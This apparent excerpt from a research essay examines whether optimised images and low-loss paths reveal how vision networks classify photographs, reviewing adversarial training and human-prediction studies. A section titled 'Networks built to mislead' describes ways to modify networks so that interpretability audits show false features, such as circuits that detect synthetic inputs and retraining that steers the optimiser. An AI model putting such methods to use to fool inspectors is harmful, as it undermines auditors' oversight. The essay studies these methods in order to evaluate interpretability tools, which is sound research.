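Testing with small random changes to the image takes less compute, because it needs no other networks. When Crawford and colleagues flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured attacked images, as is done in training, 95 per cent of ordinary attacks kept their wrong label. Only 4 per cent of attacks made with Nakkiran's method kept theirs, and 86 per cent went back to the right label. One could apply the same changes to bypass points on GoogLeNet and on the vision transformer that Vrabel and colleagues tested, which was trained with a sharpness-aware method. If the results in the table carry over to transformers, the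 transformer's bypass points should rely less on quirks.

### Recognisable images from adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training can make the shared features visible. In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues changed one training image until its activations in the last hidden layer resembled those of a second, unrelated image. On an ordinary network, the result still looked like the first image. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment on an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, and only the adversarially trained network produced images that looked related to the second image's class.

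The logits depend only on the last hidden layer, so if the second image is class-optimal and the altered image matches it closely enough in that layer, the altered image is nearly class-optimal too. On the ordinary network, the two images then share almost everything that the last layer uses, but a person sees two different objects and can miss the shared features entirely.

Ilyas and colleagues offer a simplified model of why adversarial training helps. In it, two classes form bell-shaped clouds with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ, which describes their spread. The gradient of an ordinary classifier points along Σ⁻¹μ, so it gives more weight to directions with little spread, even if the classes differ only slightly along them. Adversarial training makes the classifier behave as if the spread were more even, which turns the gradient towards the line between the two means.

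Suppose that μ = (1, 0.2), with a variance of 1 in the first direction and 0.01 in the second. The ordinary gradient points along (1, 20), about 76 degrees away from μ. If the adversary is strong enough to set the mixing term in their formula to 1, the angle shrinks to about 14 degrees. An optimiser that follows this new gradient changes the image mainly in the direction where the two classes' averages differ most, which people are more likely to recognise.

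Experiments with people suggest the same conclusion. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a study by Guy Gaziv and colleagues, who trained networks to withstand image changes of length up to 10 and then optimised changes of length up to 30. For comparison, two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. The optimised changes altered what people reported seeing in images shown for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same length had no effect.

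A path between class-optimal inputs of an adversarially trained network might therefore be easier to interpret, because a viewer could watch one recognisable pattern fade as another appeared. But a network whose class-optimal inputs are recognisable can still be insensitive to much of what people see. In the triangle test, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 assigned higher confidence to the source class than the ordinary one did (0.83 against 0.56), on images that mostly resemble other classes. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that networks trained to resist small changes are more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that alter an image's true class but not the prediction. The patterns in a recognisable class-optimal image are sufficient for the network to predict the class, but it may not need all of them.

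The images also show the features of the adversarially trained network, which may differ from those of an ordinary network trained on the same photographs. Crawford and colleagues found that these features are hard to pass on, even through images optimised to contain only robust features. A network with ordinary training on such images classified 2.0 per cent of images correctly under attacks of size 8/255, compared with 61.6 per cent for an adversarially trained network. Most of the successful attacks exploited non-robust features, which the ordinarily trained network had learned from the supposedly robust images.

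### Measuring features along a path

Paths could still be useful for studying features, as Vrabel and colleagues suggest. A single optimised image shows one combination of patterns that is enough for the network to assign the class. A path is a series of such images that changes in small steps, so a researcher could see which patterns persist, which fade and whether one can replace another while the network's confidence stays high.

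Vrabel and colleagues have so far reported only the loss along their paths, not hidden activations or concept scores, which measure how strongly a named concept appears in a network's activations. The hidden-layer paths that Gu and Borovykh found don't provide this information because they consist of chosen activations, not activations recorded from a series of images.

The last hidden layer is a convenient place to start. If h(i) is the activation of unit i in that layer and w(c, i) is the weight from that unit to class c, the lead of class c over a rival k is

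z(c) − z(k) = Σ [w(c, i) − w(k, i)] h(i) + constant

The sum has one term for each unit, which gives exactly that unit's contribution to the lead. If the same few units provide most of the lead throughout the path, the inputs probably share features at this level. If the contributions shift from one group of units to another, the path shows an exchange instead.

Such a score needs a baseline, because some overlap is unavoidable. The contributions in any class-optimal input must add up to a large positive lead, even in a network with random weights. One would have to compare connected inputs with randomly chosen class-optimal inputs, and trained networks with untrained ones.

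A feature can activate strongly even if the network does not rely on it, so testing for reliance also requires removing the feature. The table shows the results of setting a or b to zero in the two-feature networks.

| Rule | Input (a, b) | Lead | Lead without a | Lead without b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either pattern is enough | (1, 0) | 10 | −10 | 10 |
| Either pattern is enough | (1, 1) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
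| Either pattern is enough | (0, 1) | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| Contributions add | (1, 0) | 10 | −10 | 10 |
| Contributions add | (0.5, 0.5) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Contributions add | (0, 1) | 10 | 10 | −10 |

At (1, 1), removing either pattern alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the lead to −10. Removing features one at a time could therefore miss ones that matter, so researchers would also have to remove them in groups, and the number of possible groups grows quickly.

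The endpoints alone would show that dimples and grass are each sufficient. The intermediate images add information about how the two interact. Under the first rule, one pattern can substitute for the other, and under the second, half of each is enough.

A pattern may also persist along a path merely because the bypass procedure penalises large changes, and so tends to keep whatever the blend of the two images already contains. To test whether the pattern is necessary for the class, one could repeat the search with an added penalty on the pattern's activation. If this finds a low-loss path without the pattern, the pattern isn't necessary, but a failed search would be inconclusive.

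Concept scores may also be misleading on synthetic images. In an objection to the definition of a non-robust feature, Nakkiran argues that for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all real data. A dimple detector tested only on photographs might therefore give high scores to synthetic images without dimples. The optimiser that produced the noise-like golf ball could have raised such a score by accident. Detectors trained on the activations of several separately trained networks would be a useful check, since a pattern that exploits a quirk of one network is unlikely to raise the score in the others.

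## Do optimised images explain how a network handles photographs?

An optimised image shows that a particular arrangement of pixels gives a class a high score. It can show how the network recognises photographs only if the network handles both kinds of image in much the same way. Researchers have tested this assumption by measuring activity inside networks and by asking people to predict how a network will respond to photographs. The results mostly count against the assumption, but nearly all of them concern one optimisation method, introduced by Olah and colleagues in 2017.

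### Do photographs and optimised images take the same route?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, compared the activity that the two kinds of image produce in GoogLeNet, the network on which Vrabel and colleagues joined their two golf balls. They picked ten ImageNet classes at random and optimised ten images for each. For every layer, they then measured three average similarities:

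- s(same), between two photographs of the same class
- s(different), between photographs of two different classes
- s(optimised), between a photograph and an optimised image for its class

The measure is Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks all the activations in a layer from lowest to highest, once for each image, and compares the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. The researchers then rescaled the result:

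score = [s(optimised) − s(different)] / [s(same) − s(different)]

The score is 1 if an optimised image resembles photographs of its class as closely as they resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them no more than a photograph of something else does. For example, if photographs of a class had an average similarity of 0.30 to one another, 0.20 to photographs of other things and 0.22 to the optimised image, the score would be 0.2.

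The researchers counted 138 layers and sub-layers in GoogLeNet, the largest of which holds 802,816 values. Comparing every pair of ImageNet validation photographs would have taken about 1,800 years, so they used samples. The similarity score stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures showed the same pattern.

The late rise in similarity is limited evidence that optimised images explain how the network handles photographs. The optimised images and the correctly classified photographs all strongly activate the same output, so the activity they produce has to become similar somewhere before that output.

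Geirhos and colleagues used two other collections of photographs to check whether any unfamiliar image would score badly. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for standard networks, and NINCO contains only objects from outside those classes. In both, two photographs of the same class still produced much more similar activity than an optimised image and an ImageNet photograph did, except in the last few layers. The comparison isn't quite parallel, because two unfamiliar photographs of the same thing have a lot in common. But it does suggest that unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the optimised images' poor scores, unless those images are much further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

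Geirhos and colleagues may go too far in concluding that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. The correlation covers all the activity in a layer, including responses to the grass and sky around a golf ball, which an optimised image is supposed to leave out. It also depends on where in the image each feature appears. An image that isolated exactly what the network uses to recognise golf balls could therefore get a low score. The researchers accept that low-level features may differ, but they expect a good visualisation to match photographs in the middle and later layers, where units respond to parts of objects. A fairer test would average each channel over all positions and count only the units that contribute to the class's logit.

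Newer methods might also do better. VITAL, for instance, should raise the similarity, though partly because it optimises images to match the activations of photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recommend running their check on every new method, but they warn that passing it is not enough. Suppose that every cow in the training data stands on grass and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the check but still mislead viewers about what the unit detects.

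### Can people predict the response to a photograph?

If an optimised image is a good explanation, someone who has studied it should be able to predict how the network will respond to a new photograph. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on channels in GoogLeNet's inner layers. In the main version, participants saw nine reference images that activate a channel strongly and nine that activate it least. The reference images were either optimised or taken from ImageNet. Participants then chose which of two new photographs activates the channel strongly, so guessing would be right half the time.

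The table shows their results, together with those of a later experiment described below.

| Experiment | Participants | Correct with optimised images | Correct with photographs | Correct with no reference images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | 10 | 82% | 92% | Close to 50% |
| Second experiment, same references | 23 in all | 72% | 91% | – |
| Second experiment, one reference image | 23 in all | 64–65% | 73% | – |
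| Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph | 50 per condition | 67–68% | 66–67% | 60% |

Optimised images clearly helped, but photographs helped more. In the first experiment, participants who answered correctly were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and channels the researchers had picked as easy to interpret gave only slightly better results than random ones. The score with photographs hardly changed between the two experiments, but the score with optimised images fell by ten points, so the 82 per cent may be somewhat high.

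Photographs may have an unfair advantage as references, because the participants also had to judge photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that such explanations are mainly meant to show how a network behaves on natural images, which seems right for the question here.

Olah and colleagues had claimed, more specifically, that optimised images can help separate features that appear together in photographs. Dog eyes nearly always appear with dog faces, so photographs cannot easily show which of the two a unit responds to, but an optimised image might contain only the eyes. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether people can use this information. They made two versions of a photograph, each with a 90 by 90 pixel square covered. They placed the square to lower the unit's activation as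 much as possible in one version and as little as possible in the other. Participants had to say which version activated the unit more.

As the last row of the table shows, optimised images raised accuracy by only seven or eight points over no reference images, and photographs did just as well. Always choosing the version that left the main object uncovered gave 63 per cent accuracy without any reference images, as did always choosing the version whose covered area had less contrast. Two of the researchers, who knew the task thoroughly, scored only one to six points higher than the online participants, so the low scores probably don't reflect carelessness.

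A common reply to such criticism is that optimised images should be used together with natural ones. In the experiment, one group saw five photographs and four optimised images for each unit, but was no more accurate than people who saw only one kind. However, a fixed square is a crude way to remove a feature, and a more precise intervention might have shown a benefit.

Larger networks do not seem to be easier to interpret. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the first kind of task on nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million weights to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some had been trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks. With photographs as references,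 people were right about 80 per cent of the time on every network, and they did no better on the newer networks than on GoogLeNet. Optimised images helped less than photographs on every network where the researchers tested both. They did not test optimised images on the vision transformers because they found no sound method for making such images.

An adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored significantly higher with optimised images than an ordinary ResNet-50, which is consistent with the more recognisable images that such networks produce. Even on this network, photographs were far more useful than optimised images.

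These scores depend on using photographs with extreme activations. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues made the task slightly harder by taking the strongly activating photograph from the 99th percentile instead of the very top, and they made a matching change for the weakly activating photograph. In a training set of 1.28 million images, about 12,800 activate the unit more strongly than a photograph at the 99th percentile. Accuracy with optimised images fell almost to chance, and accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply. People had apparently learned what the most extreme images look like, but little about how the unit responds to other images.

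These results may depend partly on the method. Fel and colleagues' MACO images improved people's predictions on a similar task, but that study used class outputs, whereas the experiments above used inner units, whose meaning nobody knows in advance. The favourable ratings for VITAL do not measure whether its images help people predict the network's responses, because people only judged what the images showed.

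### Networks built to mislead

Geirhos and colleagues also changed networks so that the networks' optimised images are misleading. This shows that a network's behaviour on photographs barely constrains what an optimiser will find.

Their first method adds a small circuit. Suppose that unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. A separate classifier E outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image that comes from an optimiser. Three new units then combine these signals:

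B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

Here k is a constant at least as large as any activation of D or F. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0, C equals F, and unit A responds to feathers. During optimisation, E is 0, so C is 0, B equals D, and the optimiser produces a doughnut. The optimised image therefore doesn't show what A detects in photographs.

The circuit works because a simple classifier can tell photographs from optimised images at every stage of optimisation, from the initial noise to the finished picture. It classified 99.49 per cent of new images correctly. The researchers replaced every output of GoogLeNet with such a circuit, so that optimising for one class produced the visualisation of another. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. They could also make the optimiser produce the Mona Lisa by building a pattern into the weights.

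The second method needs no classifier. It adds a signal that stays at zero until a unit's activation exceeds the highest level that any photograph produces. Optimised images usually go well beyond that level, so the signal steers the optimiser. Optimising each of the 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then produced nearly the same picture, and the network's accuracy did not change. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the gap between photographs and optimised images was smaller, and some photographs produced higher activations than the optimised images did. The researchers therefore had to lower the threshold, which reduced accuracy by 0.14 percentage points.

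An inspector could find these additions by looking at the network's structure. Later methods hide the change in the existing weights. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, retrain a network so that the region between random noise and a chosen picture t slopes towards t. Within that region, the unit's activation becomes

f(x) = constant − (γ/2)‖x − t‖²

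where γ sets the steepness. The gradient is γ(t − x), which always points at the chosen picture. With a learning rate of η, each step shortens the remaining distance by a factor of 1 − ηγ. If ηγ is 0.1, about half of one per cent of the distance remains after 50 steps. A second term in the training keeps the network's activations on ordinary images close to their original values.

The proof covers only plain gradient ascent, but the method also works, less precisely, against optimisers that use random transformations. On small networks, the method reproduced the chosen picture almost perfectly. On a ResNet-50, the optimised image had the chosen Dalmatian's eyes and fur, but not the original photograph's composition. Bareeva and colleagues also propose a defence that recovers the unit's true meaning.

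Looking at strongly activating photographs as well gives only partial protection. *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues, 2023) showed that retraining can also change which images from a dataset activate a unit most. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) describes an attack that makes both kinds of explanation misleading. That attack had little effect on diagrams of how units connect across layers, but a second attack aimed at those diagrams changed them too.

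All these methods require someone who wants to deceive, so they matter much more to an auditor who receives a network from a company with something to hide than to researchers who trained the network themselves. But ordinary training doesn't control how a network responds to optimised images either. It adjusts the weights to suit the training images, and an optimiser that starts from noise may never produce anything similar to those images.

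### What would make an optimised image informative?

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what one must know about a unit to guarantee that its visualisation helps. They treat the unit as a function f that gives every image a number between 0 and 1. An ideal visualisation provides f's lowest and highest values and one image for each. The viewer may then use any rule to predict the value of f for other images.

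Without looking at the two images, a viewer can guess the value halfway between the lowest and the highest and never be wrong by more than half the range. The researchers proved that no rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. The same is true for trained networks, for functions made of linear pieces, and for functions that only rise or only fall. In all these cases, a viewer cannot be sure whether a new image gives a value closer to the highest or the lowest.

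An example with two pixel values, x and y, each between 0 and 1, shows why even a linear function can cause trouble. Consider two units:

f₁ = 0.99x + 0.01(1 − y)

f₂ = 0.01x + 0.99(1 − y)

Both units are highest at (1, 0), where they equal 1, and lowest at (0, 1), where they equal 0, so their visualisations are identical. But the first unit responds almost entirely to x and the second almost entirely to y. At (1, 1), the first has a value of 0.99 and the second a value of 0.01.

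In this example, a different objective solves the problem. If the objective penalises the size of the pixel values and their range is unlimited, the best image for a linear unit is proportional to its weights, so the two units would give clearly different images. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation can make linear functions predictable in this way. This supports using better objectives, but it relies on knowing that the unit is linear.

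A known limit on how fast the function can change also helps, if the limit is tight. Suppose a function of a single pixel value x has its lowest value, 0, at x = 0 and its highest, 1, at x = 1. If the slope can never exceed 1, the function must be the straight line between those points, so the visualisation determines it completely. If the slope can reach 2, the function could stay at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rise, or it could already have reached 1 by that point, so the visualisation doesn't narrow down the value there. Real classifiers are usually very sensitive to small pixel changes, so their limits are far from tight.

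These theorems describe the worst case over both functions and images. They show that a visualisation could mislead, not that it usually does, so they are compatible with the 82 per cent that people scored in the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues. Training on photographs may tend to produce units whose extremes are informative, but no theorem establishes this.

There is weak evidence that simpler units are easier to understand. Among 84 GoogLeNet units, people did better on those whose gradient changed direction less over the first steps of optimisation (a rank correlation of −0.36 between the angle of change and people's scores). A second measure, how far the whole optimisation path strays from a straight line, was unrelated to the scores. Geirhos and colleagues consider the finding preliminary.

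### Finding a cue and then testing it

An optimised image can suggest hypotheses for researchers to test on photographs, which makes it useful even if it is not a reliable explanation. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images this way, for exploration rather than confirmation.

In 2015, Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka at Google optimised images for the class "dumbbell", and the resulting pictures showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. The arm is a spurious cue, a pattern that often accompanies the object but is not part of it. Someone who looked only at the training photographs could easily miss this cue, because an arm holding a dumbbell looks normal.

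The optimised image alone doesn't show how much the network relies on the arm. One could test this by covering the arm in some photographs of people lifting dumbbells, covering an equally large area of background in others, and comparing the loss. Photographs of dumbbells lying on the floor would provide a second test. Because both tests use photographs, their results wouldn't depend on whether the network handled the optimised image in an unusual way.

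Bareeva and colleagues list other successful uses of strongly activating images, such as finding units linked to undesirable behaviour and detecting backdoors, hidden triggers that someone has planted in a network. In such work, missing a cue is more serious than following a false lead, which only wastes a test. A network may still use arms in photographs even if an optimised image shows none, because one image need not contain every pattern that raises the score.

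### What this means for paths

Most images on a low-loss path are unlike any photograph. Those between two photographs are blends of the two with a faint optimised pattern, and a path between two synthetic images may lie entirely outside the range of photographs. A path can therefore give an accurate picture of the network's function but little information about its normal use.

Suppose someone installs the circuit in GoogLeNet so that it swaps the outputs for "golf ball" and "jackfruit", but only for synthetic images. A synthetic image that is class-optimal for "golf ball" now contains whatever the jackfruit output used to respond to. A path on which the loss never exceeds δ could connect two such images, as long as the added classifier recognises every image on the path as synthetic. Anyone who studied that path to learn how the network recognises golf balls would instead be studying the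 features it uses to recognise jackfruit, even though the network would still classify photographs of both almost exactly as before. Nothing suggests that ordinary networks contain such a switch.

Paths between photographs are probably the safest to interpret, because their endpoints are real images and the bypass pattern is faint. The middle of such a path is still a blend of two photographs. Some networks are trained on blended photographs, though, and for them even the middle may be fairly similar to the training data.

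The similarity score that Geirhos and colleagues developed could show where along a path the network stops processing images as it does photographs. For each image on the path, the score would compare the activity in every layer with that of photographs of the class. Scores along the straight line between the endpoints would serve as a baseline. If the score drops equally on both, blending is the cause. If it drops only on the low-loss path, the optimised pattern keeps confidence high by making the network process the image differently from a photograph.

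Any conclusion about learned features drawn from a path also needs testing on photographs. For example, if mown grass replaces a golf ball's dimples along a low-loss path, the network can be tested on photographs of empty lawns. If it does not classify them as golf balls, the substitution works only in optimised images.
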